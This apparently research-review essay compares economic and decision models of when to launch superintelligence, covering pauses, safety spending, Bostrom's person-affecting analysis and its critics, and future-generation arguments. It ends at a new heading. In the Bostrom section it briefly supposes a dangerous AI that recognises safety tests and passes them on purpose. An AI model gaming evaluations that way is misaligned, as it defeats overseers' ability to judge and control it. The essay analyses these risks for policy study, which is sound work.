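Jones's models don't include the option of waiting for a safer AI, though he says that waiting may be best while the risk is still falling. Houlden adds that option, along with ordinary growth in the simpler model. When γ is just above 1, growth under AI is 10 percent and the yearly risk is 1 percent, adding ordinary growth alone cuts the best running time for AI from 37 years to 15. More risk-averse planners would keep AI switched off altogether if they could expect 2 percent growth without it.

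Houlden then considers a six-month pause before running an AI that brings 30 percent growth at a 1 percent yearly risk. He assumes that the pause lowers the yearly risk to 0.95 or 0.9 percent. He finds the pause worthwhile only when γ is low and either the discount rate is also low or the risk falls to 0.9 percent. In the best case, the pause raises the value of the future by 3.27 percent, and the losses in other cases are around 0.4 percent.

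The least cautious planner gains the most from a pause because that planner would run the AI the longest. By Jones's rule, a planner with logarithmic utility would run this AI for 80 years, so even a small cut in the yearly risk lowers the danger in each of those years. A planner with γ at 2 would run it for about five years and has much less risk to remove.

Houlden also lets the planner choose how long to pause, with the yearly risk falling by about 10 or 20 percent for each year of waiting. At the slower rate, waiting five years would cut the yearly risk from 1 percent to 0.6 percent, and waiting 13 years would cut it to 0.27 percent. He originally found that pausing at all was worthwhile only if the risk fell quickly and either γ or the discount rate was low.

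In August 2025 Houlden corrected this result. His program had chosen pauses that were better than slightly shorter or longer ones, without checking very different lengths. With the new code, pausing is best in additional cases. He left the old table in the post, so anyone who quotes it will understate the case for a pause. He also warns against taking any of the numbers too literally, since a pause makes AI safer only if people use it for safety research.

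Developers could also slow down without stopping, by putting a smaller share of their resources into making AI more capable. A formula in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) shows that this might achieve little. Suppose resources double every year, progress is proportional to the resources spent on it, and a dangerous capability is three years away. Halving the share spent on capabilities would delay it by only about 11 months, because growing resources soon make up for the cut.

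### When harm cannot be undone

Jones's planner makes one decision for the whole economy and learns nothing along the way. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, let each industry adopt AI at a different time while society learns whether it is dangerous. The disaster in their model is usually one that people survive. Society might discover, for example, that AI spreads disinformation that damages democracy, and some industries then can't go back to the old technology.

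Acemoglu and Lensman start with a 20 percent probability that a disaster is coming. If one is, it takes 20 years to arrive on average, so each year without a disaster lowers that probability. It falls to about 8 percent after 20 such years and about 3 percent after 40. They assume that half of the industries using AI when the disaster strikes cannot stop using it, and that the damage is one to five times what the technology produces.

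If AI raises growth from 2 to 2.6 percent, the best plan takes about 40 years to bring it into every industry, but almost 60 years if AI raises growth to 3.8 percent. The better technology should spread more slowly partly because a more capable technology does more damage when something goes wrong. Faster growth also puts more of the benefits in the distant future, so a few years' delay loses a smaller fraction of the total. If the damage is smaller than the technology's output, a better technology should instead spread faster, because using AI is then worthwhile even after a disaster.

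These timetables are a poor guide to superintelligence. The model works only if growth stays below the discount rate, which Acemoglu and Lensman set at 4 percent, so it can't be used with Jones's 10 percent growth. Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that a disaster is equally likely to become apparent however many industries use the technology. This may be roughly right for disinformation, but the danger of a superintelligence may not become apparent until somebody builds it. They acknowledge that if early use taught people about the dangers, experiments in a few industries might be better than waiting.

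Acemoglu and Lensman conclude that a company that bears only part of the damage from AI will adopt it too early, and that the industries that could do the most harm to society may be among the first to adopt it. A social media platform, for example, might profit from disinformation that damages democracy. They suggest taxing the use of AI in each industry according to the harm it could do there, or keeping it out of the most dangerous industries until the risk is low.

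### What to spend on safety

Besides waiting, society can pay to make AI safer. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that somebody will develop advanced AI and asks what share of GDP should go toward reducing the danger. He notes that Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in lost economic activity to limit Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent. If AI has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone and a life is valued at $10 million, removing that risk would be worth $100,000 to each American, which is more than a year's GDP per person.

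Money can probably remove only some of the risk. In Jones's baseline case, AI has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone at the end of ten years. Safety spending can eliminate at most half of that risk, and spending one year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part. Jones calculates that a selfish decision-maker who gives no weight to future generations should spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent.

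Nobody knows the right inputs, so Jones ran 10 million simulations with a range of values for each. For example, the risk varied between 0 and 2 percent, and the value of a life between $5 million and $15 million. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, and it was at least 1 percent in about two thirds of the simulations. When Jones raised the maximum risk to 10 percent, the average rose to 20.7 percent.

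In 33.1 percent of the original simulations, the best level of spending was zero. In most of these, the risk was very small and spending did little to reduce it. Jones gives the example of a risk of 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, with everything else as in the baseline.

Even the baseline spending looks far too high on the paper's own assumptions. Spending a year's GDP would lower the risk by a quarter of a percentage point. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth $25,000 per person, but a year's GDP is about $85,000 per person. Even the first dollars spent, which do the most good, would return only about 40 cents each. The March 2025 draft seems to count the benefits of ten years of spending but the cost of only one year.

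If we count the cost of spending in all ten years and keep the rest of the model unchanged, a selfish person facing a ten-year risk of 1 percent should spend nothing. Spending becomes worthwhile once the risk exceeds about 2.4 percent. The best level is 8.3 percent of GDP at a 5 percent risk, and Jones's 15.8 percent is the best level at a 10 percent risk. The average from his simulations would also fall.

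Jones's case for heavy spending therefore still holds for someone like Hubinger, who puts the ten-year risk above 10 percent. At a 1 percent risk, it holds only for people who care about more than themselves. Jones also tried giving weight to one future generation as large as the present one. With the same correction, that would justify spending about 5 percent of GDP a year.

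## How much risk longer lives could justify

In Jones's models, an AI that halved mortality justified far more risk than one that only made people rich. Bostrom treats longer life as the main benefit and asks when people alive today should want somebody to launch a superintelligence. He proposes comparing the launch to heart surgery instead of the more popular Russian roulette, which a healthy person can decline to play. His models have a number for each thing a patient would want to know: how dangerous the operation is, how fast the disease is progressing, whether a better surgeon will be available next year and how good life would be afterward.

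The comparison with surgery fits less well in two respects. A patient who dies during surgery is survived by family, friends and the rest of the world, but a failed AI launch would leave nobody alive. The patient also risks only their own life and usually consents first, whereas a launch would risk the lives of people who had not agreed to it.

Bostrom limits the question in two ways. He takes the person-affecting view, so he gives no weight to the future generations that extinction would prevent. He also keeps to what he calls mundane considerations and leaves out "arcane" ones, such as the chance that we live in a computer simulation, the existence of aliens and the moral status of digital minds. He thinks these matter but would obscure some simpler points.

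### Now or never

The simplest model compares launching superintelligence today with never launching it, and its break-even probability of extinction is 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent. The 40 is the average number of years people have left without superintelligence, roughly worldwide life expectancy (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). The 1,400 is Bostrom's estimate of how many more years someone would live on average if they permanently kept the mortality risk of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country. That risk is about 0.07 percent a year, which gives 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years.

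The result depends mostly on a cure for aging. If superintelligence added only 20 years, so that people had 60 left instead of 40, the break-even probability would be 1 − 40/60, or 33 percent. Bostrom also allows for life to be better after the launch, by counting one year at twice the quality as two years.

| Years left after a successful launch | *p\** if life is no better | *p\** if life is twice as good |
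|---|---|---|
| 44 | 9% | 55% |
| 60 | 33% | 67% |
| 80 | 50% | 75% |
| 200 | 80% | 90% |
| 1,400 | 97% | 99% |

The model assumes that success brings rejuvenation and that everyone gets it. Suppose instead that you have a one-in-10 chance of getting the treatment, and otherwise live out your 40 years. Your life expectancy after a successful launch is then 176 years, and your break-even probability is 77 percent. With a one-in-100 chance of treatment, the break-even probability falls to 25 percent. Bostrom calls 1,400 years conservative because superintelligence could also prevent accidents and infections, and might even copy people's minds onto computers. This is a reasonable argument that the gain could be large, but it doesn't make the gain certain. He doesn't address in the paper which people and countries would benefit most.

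In these models, *p* is the probability that everyone dies, not that people lose control. A superintelligence with the wrong goals might spare people, so Bostrom thinks the tolerable probability of launching one with the wrong goals could be higher than 97 percent, and plausibly as high as 100. This makes sense only if length and quality of life are all that matter. A person who objects to being ruled by a machine, even in comfort, would accept only a lower probability. The model also gives every life a positive value, which excludes outcomes worse than death, such as permanent and miserable servitude.

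### Now or later

The 97 percent figure leaves out the option of launching later. Bostrom's second model adds that option and assumes that safety research removes the same fraction of the remaining risk every year.

Suppose the extinction risk is 50 percent and a year of research cuts it by a tenth, to 45 percent. Each person who lives to see the launch then gains an expected 70 years of life (5 percent of 1,400), plus the year spent waiting. But with 40 years left on average, each person has about a 2.5 percent chance of dying during that year. Anyone who dies loses a 50 percent chance of 1,400 years. Waiting is clearly better, because the expected loss is only 17.5 years, much less than the gain.

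Once the risk is down to 10 percent, another year of research removes only one percentage point, an expected gain of 14 years of life. Dying during that year now means losing a 90 percent chance of 1,400 years, so the expected loss from waiting has risen to 31.5 years, which exceeds the gain and makes it better to launch.

The two sides balance somewhere in between. Let *m*₀ be the yearly chance of dying before the launch, *m*₁ the yearly chance after a successful one, and *k* the yearly rate at which the risk shrinks. Waiting a little longer breaks even when

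*k* × *p* + *m*₁ = *m*₀ × (1 − *p*)

On the left are the gain in safety and the value of the time lived while waiting, and on the right is the chance of dying too early to benefit. Solving for *p* gives the launch threshold:

*p* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *k*)

People should wait while the risk is above the threshold and launch when it reaches the threshold. With *m*₀ at 1/40, *m*₁ at 1/1,400 and a risk that falls by a tenth each year (a *k* of about 0.105), the threshold is about 19 percent. A risk that starts at 50 percent falls to that level in about 9.4 years. Waiting that long raises life expectancy from 700 years to about 910, although about a fifth of the people now alive would die before the launch.

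These inputs are only illustrative, since nobody knows *k*, but they show that the 97 percent figure is little help in deciding when to launch. At a risk of 50 percent, the same person would rather wait nine years than launch today, even though they would launch today if the only alternative were never launching.

| Share of the risk that research removes each year | Launch threshold | Wait if the risk starts at 50% |
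|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97% | None |
| 1% | 69% | None |
| 5% | 32% | 8.8 years |
| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3% | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1% | 1.7 years |

The wait is shorter when research is either very slow or very fast. If research achieves almost nothing, people die while waiting and gain little safety. If it works very quickly, people should wait for a much lower risk, but they reach it soon. The wait is longest when the speed of research is between these extremes, or when the starting risk is very high. With a starting risk of 95 percent and research that removes 1 percent of it a year, the wait is about 31 years.

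Häggström objects that in some cases the paper recommends launching immediately at a risk of 95 percent. He is right, but in this model waiting is better at that level of risk unless research removes less than about 0.06 percent of the risk each year.

The model also overstates the harm of a short delay. A constant 2.5 percent yearly chance of death gives people 40 more years on average, but among 8.3 billion people it would mean about 207 million deaths in the first year. The actual number is about 62 million, because most people are still far from old age. If we use the actual death rate of about 0.75 percent for *m*₀, the threshold falls from 19 percent to 6 percent. It would rise again as today's population aged, but people who started from a risk of 50 percent would still wait much longer than 9.4 years.

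### Impatience, better lives and caution

Discounting usually favors a later launch, since most of the years a launch could add are far off. Bostrom discounts only for pure impatience, which means caring less about a benefit just because it comes later. He leaves out the chance of dying before the benefit arrives because the model already accounts for it elsewhere.

A discount rate of 3 percent lowers the launch threshold in the example from 19 to 15 percent and lengthens the wait to 11.3 years. The effect is much larger when research is slow. If the risk starts at 50 percent and research removes only 1 percent of it each year, discounting at 3 percent changes the best choice from launching immediately to waiting 29 years. If the choice is between launching now and never launching, the same discount rate lowers the break-even probability from 97 to 44 percent.

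If life would also be better after the launch, impatience can have the opposite effect. The waits below come from Bostrom's appendices and assume a starting risk of 50 percent that falls by a tenth each year.

| Discount rate | Wait if life is no better afterward | Wait if life is twice as good |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 10.4 years | 7.7 years |
| 3% | 11.3 years | 6.7 years |
| 5% | 12.5 years | 5.7 years |

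In the middle column, more impatient people wait longer, because they care less about the extra centuries. In the last column, they launch sooner, because they don't want to put off the improvement. But no improvement is large enough to justify launching however high the risk. Even if life after the launch were infinitely good, people with a 3 percent discount rate would still wait about 3.6 years, because research in those years raises their chance of reaching that life by more than the delay lowers it.

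Bostrom also considers people who value extra years less the more years they already have. He sets γ, their risk aversion over years of life, at 0.26, based on studies of how people value length of life. (Jones's γ applies to consumption instead.) The waits become somewhat longer, and Bostrom concludes that even substantial risk aversion wouldn't radically change the results.

A γ of 0.26 is fairly mild, though. Bostrom observes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. A healthy person with a γ of 0.26 and 40 years left would also refuse, but would gamble on getting 80 years if the chance of dying today were just under 40 percent.

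Readers can use this bet to work out their own break-even probability. Going from 40 years to 1,400 takes a little more than five doublings, and with the kind of utility function Bostrom uses, a person would accept the same risk for each doubling. Someone who would risk at most 10 percent to double their remaining life would therefore accept about 42 percent for the full 1,400 years. Someone who would risk at most 1 percent would accept about 5 percent. Caution about one's own life can therefore lower the acceptable risk from 97 percent to about 5 percent, even without any concern for future generations.

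Häggström expects most people to be at least that cautious. He imagines asking the average person what chance of dying in an AI apocalypse they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000. He thinks they would most likely dismiss the question rudely rather than answer 95, 20 or even 1 percent. People's first reaction to such a strange offer is weak evidence of what they would choose after thinking about it. The studies behind Bostrom's γ are also weak evidence of this, since nobody in them had experienced living for centuries.

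### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Bostrom first assumes that somebody could launch a superintelligence today and that safety research always progresses at the same rate, then drops both assumptions. Until AGI exists, researchers can study only weaker systems and guess which of their methods will still work on AGI. Once it exists, they can examine the real system, test how it fails and use it to help with the research.

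He therefore expects a burst of very rapid progress lasting weeks or months, then about a year of fast progress. Once the easier problems are solved, he expects research to return to its earlier pace for several years and eventually become much slower. If this is right, the best time to pause is just after AGI becomes available. In many of his scenarios, the best pause lasts a few months or years.

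He would also hurry to reach that point, because research may reduce the risk faster once AGI exists. As an invented example, suppose the risk today is 50 percent, and research removes 5 percent of it each year before AGI exists and 60 percent in the first year afterward.

| Plan | Launch | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| AGI in five years, no pause | Year 5 | 39% |
| AGI in three years, no pause | Year 3 | 43% |
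| AGI in three years, one-year pause | Year 4 | 17% |
| AGI in five years, one-year pause | Year 6 | 15% |

Hurrying and then pausing is better than the first plan because the launch comes a year earlier and at less than half the risk. Bostrom calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one of his own scenarios, AGI would normally take five years, but at one level of starting risk the best plan is to launch after 1.3 years.

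Nearly all the benefit in this case comes from the pause. A developer who hurries and then doesn't pause faces the highest risk in the table. The case for hurrying is weaker than the case for pausing. With Bostrom's 2.5 percent mortality, the third plan gives people a longer life expectancy than the fourth, because the fourth plan's two extra years of deaths outweigh its safety gain of less than two percentage points. With the actual death rate of 0.75 percent, the fourth plan is better. So someone could agree with Bostrom about the burst of progress and still see no reason to rush toward it.

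Bostrom also considers a version with safety tests, in which nobody knows how dangerous the first AGI is. Its risk is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent, which averages 50 percent. Researchers test the system each time they remove another fifth of the remaining risk. Its chance of failing equals its risk at that moment, so a system with an 80 percent risk fails four times out of five.

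If researchers could run even a crude test like this at the very start, a pass would lower the average risk from 50 percent to about 20, and a failure would raise it to about 80. The tests are much worse at telling a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one. Since people learn as they go, they should launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing, rather than fix a launch date in advance. Bostrom notes that this helps only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results. It also requires tests that a dangerous system can't recognize and pass on purpose, which he assumes in his model.

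The harm done by pausing could change too. Systems just short of AGI might help people make biological weapons or start wars, and that danger would be a reason to keep the pause short. A medical breakthrough would be a reason to wait longer. If ordinary medicine cut yearly mortality by 90 percent, the launch threshold in the earlier example would fall from 19 percent to less than 2 percent, and the wait when the risk starts at 50 percent would grow to about 32 years.

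Some readers of the paper objected that Bostrom calculates what such a breakthrough would do without estimating how likely it is. This is a real gap, because his argument for hurrying depends on there being no other way to save the people now alive. He replied that progress in longevity medicine, or in cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them), would be a good reason to launch later, but that longevity research has been slow and hardly anyone signs up for cryonics. He also thought AI short of superintelligence might speed up the medicine, which would be another reason to pause late rather than early.

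### Old and young

An average life expectancy of 40 years hides a conflict over when to launch between people who have much less time and people who have much more. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, a grandmother with ten years left should, by the formula, want to launch as soon as it reaches 48 percent. Her healthy 20-year-old granddaughter already has the low mortality that Bostrom expects superintelligence to provide, so *m*₀ equals *m*₁ and her threshold is zero. Unless she is impatient for a better life, she should wait until aging begins to threaten her, when the launch would be far safer.

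The grandmother's reason to hurry also depends on how soon the treatments would arrive. Bostrom expects medical advances from systems just short of AGI to spread slowly because they need clinical trials, but in his models mortality falls as soon as a superintelligence is launched successfully. If rejuvenation took 15 years to develop and test, the grandmother would probably not live to receive it, and an early launch would only put her remaining years at risk.

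Sick people have the same reason to hurry as old people. Poor people may also prefer an earlier launch because they have less to lose and more to gain, as in Jones's model. Bostrom points out that people in poor countries have fewer years left, on average, than people in rich countries, because their much lower life expectancy outweighs their younger age.

Many philosophers and economists think a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off, a view called prioritarianism. If the old, the sick and the poor are worse off, then on this view their interests should count for more, and the best launch date moves earlier. But it isn't obvious that the old are worse off than the young. An 80-year-old has fewer years ahead than a 20-year-old, but has already lived 80 years, and the 20-year-old may not live that long.

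Bostrom doesn't think that having lived longer weakens a person's claim to more life. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 unless they get a treatment that would let them live to 50. There is only one dose, and the 10-year-old doesn't seem to deserve it more just for being younger. He suggests that priority should depend on either how many years people have left or how long their whole lives will be. The old have priority on the first measure. In rich countries they also have priority on the second, because medicine will keep improving and today's children can expect to have longer lives than today's 80-year-olds.

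A different view, which Bostrom calls "full cup", holds that dying before about 70 is a misfortune but living much longer adds little. The old would then have little to gain from launching advanced AI, while the young could lose a normal lifespan, so the best launch date would be much later.

Bostrom rejects this view because he thinks people confuse old age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it, which superintelligence might cure. He cites a study in which more than two thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that very old people want to go on living, but it doesn't show that they would want to risk their grandchildren's lives for the chance.

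### Whether the 97 percent is advice

When a reader described 97 percent as the acceptable level of risk under the simple model, Bostrom replied that this wording could be highly misleading. The model shows only that a launch raises life expectancy at any risk below that level, and it leaves out many things that matter. He agreed with another critic that people would probably quote the paper carelessly anyway, as they do much of his work.

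Häggström accuses Bostrom of setting up a motte-and-bailey, in which a writer makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. If someone calls the paper's advice reckless, Bostrom can reply that he was only working out what one moral perspective implies. Häggström also holds him responsible for choosing to publish this perspective first. Bostrom had planned to cover the impersonal view in the same paper, but he left it out to limit the length and has said he might never write it.

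Bostrom acknowledges most of this. His subtitle refers to "existing people", and he writes that the analysis doesn't by itself support any policy. But he states without qualification that surgery is the appropriate analogy, and he ends with a slogan about what to do. Häggström's complaint is a fair criticism of those statements, but a less fair one of the models, because anyone can change their assumptions.

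### What existing people care about

Besides a long and pleasant life for themselves, most people want their children to do well, and many want humanity to continue after they die. Bostrom argues that concern for relatives roughly cancels out. A grandmother may accept a later launch for her granddaughter's sake, while the granddaughter may accept an earlier one for her grandmother's.

That doesn't work for the wish that humanity continue, because hardly anyone has the opposite wish. Bostrom agreed in discussion that people have such preferences, but said they belonged in an analysis of how to minimize existential risk. This seems wrong, since the people who have these preferences are alive now. A person-affecting view that includes what people want, as well as how long and how well they live, should count their hopes for the future even if it gives no weight to future people.

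Bostrom also argued that governments act more as if they cared only about current citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live. They spend far more on services for today's voters than on nuclear waste or climate change, and they leave large debts to the next generation. His critics agreed that people care less about the future than about the present, but pointed out that this is very different from not minding whether humanity dies out.

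Even a little concern for humanity's survival would lead people to wait much longer. In the earlier example, people who think only of their own lives launch after 9.4 years at a risk of 19 percent. If they would give up a tenth of their life expectancy to make humanity's survival more likely, they could wait until year 19 or 20, when the risk would be about 6 percent. This small sacrifice removes about two thirds of the risk, because near the best launch date a few extra years of waiting reduce each person's life expectancy very little.

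Another critic suggested applying the reasoning to earlier generations. If medieval alchemists had found an elixir with a 5 percent chance of making everyone live for 1,400 years and a 95 percent chance of killing everyone, the simple model would have favored using it, and we would probably not be here. Bostrom had already told a different critic that he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct. He thinks it may deserve a place alongside other views, and that it is worth knowing what each implies. That is a good reason to write the paper, but it also means people should consider the other views before acting on its numbers.

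Another objection rests on a footnote where Bostrom lets *p* stand for the expected fraction of people who die, instead of the chance that everyone does. On that reading, the simple model would also justify killing 97 percent of humanity for certain if the other 3 percent then lived for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find this monstrous, yet it is arguably better than a 97 percent chance of extinction, because the survivors could have children and rebuild.

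Bostrom answered that deliberately killing people at random may be worse than letting technology progress, even if the expected number of deaths is the same. He added that the lottery would make people's lives extremely unequal, which is bad if equality of outcomes matters. These are good reasons to condemn the lottery, but they don't make a 97 percent chance of extinction any more attractive, and both depend on considerations that his simple model leaves out.

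The impersonal view could reverse Bostrom's conclusion, and he used to be best known for defending that view's implications. In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), he argued that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they lowered existential risk. Häggström writes that the new paper shocked people who knew Bostrom as a leading advocate of reducing that risk. In hindsight, Häggström sees hints of the paper's position in an October 2025 interview and in *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom's book about how life could stay meaningful once AI has solved most practical problems.

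*Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's 2014 book, summarizes a passage where he notes that the person-affecting perspective favors speed, because people now alive may die within the century and advanced technology might save them. He still called reducing existential risk our principal moral priority in that book, at least from an impersonal perspective. The 2026 paper develops the person-affecting perspective in much more detail, but it doesn't explain why existing people's interests should outweigh everything that could come after them.

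## How future generations change the answer

Bostrom's 2026 paper leaves out the people who could live after a launch. Counting them usually leads to a much later launch, because extinction would then mean losing far more than eight billion lives. But it also raises questions such as what else might kill everyone during the wait and whether humanity would be safe after a successful launch.

### Astronomical waste

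*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) begins with what looks like an argument for speed. Stars are burning in empty space, and an advanced civilization could use their energy to support people. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, contains about 10¹³ stars. If each supported ten billion people, 10²³ people could live there at a time. Each second of delay in settling the supercluster would then mean losing more than ten trillion possible lives. If computers could run human minds, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives a second, by Bostrom's estimate.

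Even so, Bostrom concludes that safety matters far more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so any delay people could realistically cause would waste only a tiny share of the usable future. If that future lasts a billion years, a delay of ten million years loses 1 percent of it. Cutting existential risk by one percentage point gains about as much, so he thinks such a cut would be worth a delay of over ten million years. By the same arithmetic, waiting one year is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by one in a billion. The planner who counted only existing people needed a reduction of 0.7 percentage points, which is seven million times as large.

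The argument has four main premises:

1. People could one day settle other stars.
2. The lives they lived there would be worth living.
3. Twice as many good lives would be about twice as good.
4. Later lives count as much as earlier ones.

Bostrom says the last two can be relaxed somewhat, but the fourth can be relaxed very little. Suppose a settled supercluster would be equally valuable every year, and a delay would raise the chance of settling it from 90 to 91 percent. At a discount rate of 3 percent, that gain would justify waiting only about four months. Even at 0.01 percent, it would justify waiting about 110 years.

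Writers now mostly use "astronomical waste" to mean the loss from never settling the stars, rather than from settling them late, according to an encyclopedia entry of the same name. Bostrom also wrote in the 2003 paper that speed matters a great deal on the person-affecting view, because people alive now must survive long enough to enjoy the new technology. His 2026 paper, which shocked some of his readers, develops that point.

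### Waiting when only extinction counts

A delay of ten million years makes sense only if nothing else kills everyone in the meantime. If other dangers had a 0.1 percent chance of causing extinction each year, humanity's chance of surviving even 10,000 years would be about one in 22,000. Each year of waiting would then reduce the expected value of the future about a million times as much through those dangers as through lost starlight.

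Binder therefore leaves the lost time out of the timing model and counts the background hazard as the only downside of waiting. Binder also assumes that a successful launch secures humanity's future for good.

The launch-threshold formula from Bostrom's 2026 paper also works here, with two changes. *m*₀ becomes the yearly chance that humanity dies out, instead of the chance that a person dies, and *m*₁ becomes zero because a successful launch ends the danger. With a hazard of 0.1 percent and research that removes a tenth of the launch risk each year, the threshold is

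0.001 / (0.001 + 0.105) ≈ 0.9 percent

This agrees with Binder's result of about 1 percent. The figure is only an illustration, since nobody has measured either input, but it is far below the 19 percent that the same formula gave for individual deaths. The table keeps the speed of research the same and changes only the harm from waiting.

| Cost of waiting | Yearly rate | Launch threshold | Wait if the risk starts at 50% |
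|---|---|---|---|
| Individual deaths, Bostrom's simplified rate | 2.5% | 19% | 9 years |
| Individual deaths, actual rate | 0.75% | 6% | 20 years |
| Extinction, very dangerous world | 1% | 9% | 17 years |
| Extinction, Binder's example | 0.1% | 0.9% | 38 years |
| Extinction, natural disasters only | 0.0001% | 0.001% | About 100 years |

The last row uses an estimate, cited in *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024), that natural disasters have less than a one-in-870,000 chance of ending humanity in a given year. Nearly all of Binder's 0.1 percent must therefore come from things people do. If people could make nuclear war and engineered diseases much less likely, it would make sense to wait much longer for superintelligence.

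Waiting 38 years instead of nine would raise humanity's chance of surviving until the launch and through it from about 80 to 95 percent. At today's death rate, about 1.8 billion people would die during the extra 29 years. Much of the dispute about timing is about which deaths count against waiting. A planner using the first row and one using the fourth could agree on every fact about AI and still disagree about whether those 1.8 billion deaths are a reason to hurry.

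Binder's planner gives the 1.8 billion deaths no weight, which few people would accept. The planner would also launch immediately at a 99 percent risk of extinction if safety research stopped making progress, because the background hazard would otherwise kill everyone eventually. But with that hazard at 0.1 percent a year, humanity could expect about a thousand more years without superintelligence, and the planner treats those years as worthless.

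Binder also worries that better safety techniques could backfire. The threatened government in his example launches once the risk falls to 9 percent, so a new technique that lowered the risk from 12 to 8 percent would lead it to launch, although humanity would have done better to wait until the risk was about 1 percent.

### Repeated gambles

If every generation accepts the same extinction risk, humanity will almost certainly die out. At 1 percent per generation, its chance of surviving is 37 percent after 100 generations and about one in 23,000 after 1,000.

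Humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if the risks that successive generations accept shrink fast enough for their sum to stay finite. If the first generation accepts 10 percent and each later one accepts half as much as the one before, the risks add up to 20 percent, and humanity has an 81 percent chance of surviving all of them. If the risks instead decline more slowly, from 10 percent to a half of that, then a third, a quarter and so on, their sum grows without limit. The chance of survival then falls toward zero, though it is still 47 percent after 1,000 generations.

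*On extinction risk over time and AI* draws a stronger conclusion, that society must refuse all such risks from now on. It argues that if people can take one more risk and stop later, somebody will always persuade them to put off stopping again. It compares taking these repeated risks to playing Russian roulette a hundred times for a million dollars a round.

The mathematics doesn't support this conclusion. One 10 percent gamble followed by no others leaves a 90 percent chance of survival. The remaining worry is that a society that takes one gamble may keep taking more, like a smoker who always plans to quit after the next cigarette. This is a reasonable worry about companies and governments that face the same competitive pressure every time, but it is a reason to make the limit on risk binding, not to set it at zero.

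Refusing to launch is also a repeated gamble if the world is already dangerous. The essay allows for this by letting people take the risk if AI would lower the overall chance of extinction, or if the alternative would be worse than extinction, such as permanent worldwide tyranny. Most of what supporters claim for superintelligence falls under the first exception. One commenter replies that a successful launch differs from other gambles because it could make humanity safe enough to stop gambling.

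The strength of that reply depends on how safe the world would be after launch. If launching AI carried a 10 percent risk of extinction but otherwise eliminated a background risk of 0.1 percent a year, it would improve humanity's odds of surviving any period longer than about 105 years. If it only halved the background risk, it would improve the odds only for periods longer than about 211 years, and humanity would still almost certainly die out eventually. The comments also include the view that extinction from anything but AI is extremely unlikely for decades, which would leave plenty of time for a pause.

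### Whether faster growth is safer

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also think stopping technological development is dangerous. If the yearly hazard depends on what technology exists, a world that stopped would face today's hazard forever. They point out that returning to the technology of 1924 wouldn't help for long either, because the world would have to live through the last century's nuclear standoffs again.

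They give two reasons why faster growth could make humanity safer. The first is that people would spend less time at each dangerous stage. Suppose a stage lasts 100 years at today's pace and carries a yearly extinction risk of 0.2 percent, or about 18 percent in total. At twice the pace it lasts 50 years, and the total falls to 9.5 percent.

The second reason is that richer societies will pay more for safety, because extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose. Pollution often rises as a country industrializes and falls once people can afford to clean it up, a pattern economists call an environmental Kuznets curve. Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect existential risk to follow a similar curve. Aschenbrenner's original paper describes the present as a "time of perils", in which people have the technology to destroy themselves but aren't yet rich enough to spend much on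 preventing that.

In one of their simulations, γ is 1.5, and the hazard is 0.1 percent a year today and starts to fall in about 25 years. Humanity has about a 65 percent chance of surviving from now on. Jumping ten years ahead in technology raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, which would justify a one-off extinction risk of at most about 1.1 percent. If an AI instead permanently doubled the pace of all technology, the chance of survival would rise to at least 81 percent, which could justify a one-off risk of about 19 percent.

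These results depend on several conditions that AI may not meet:

- **The danger comes from having a technology.** As *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* notes, slowing down prolongs the state risk of having powerful models in the world but doesn't change the risk of each step to a stronger one. If each step carries a fixed risk, Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that speed makes no difference without a policy response, and if hurrying makes a step riskier, faster growth can raise the total. People could still avoid the danger by not taking the step.
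- **Everything speeds up together.** In one of their examples, safeguards improve on a fixed schedule while the dangerous technology speeds up, and humanity's chance of long-run survival falls to zero.
- **Governments respond sensibly.** *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) notes that a lack of coordination could keep societies from spending enough on safety. A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* adds that fear of being conquered can lead even very rich countries to build dangerous technology.
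- **Extra wealth loses value quickly enough.** If γ is 1 or less, people never give up enough consumption for safety, and extinction is certain in the long run.
- **Safety can keep up.** Aschenbrenner's original paper warns that catastrophe may be unavoidable if larger economies are much more dangerous and research quickly becomes less productive.

A contributor to *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* thinks the argument probably fails if the risk is low now and AI would make it very high for a while. Spending more on safety without speeding up growth would then be better. In the simple version of the model, hurrying through the dangerous stage still improves the odds of surviving forever. But people who care mostly about the next few centuries might prefer to stay at the current stage, since a world with a 0.01 percent extinction risk each year can expect to last about 10,000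 years.

The race to build superintelligence seems to fail at least the first two conditions. Much of the feared danger comes from building it, and AI is advancing much faster than the laws and institutions meant to control it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that their paper isn't an argument against regulation, and that it doesn't support Andreessen if he thinks society should never give up much consumption for safety. In the abstract of a later version, *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), they write that the growth rate that minimizes total risk "may easily be high", which leaves open whether an AI boom would exceed it.

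### If the danger never ends

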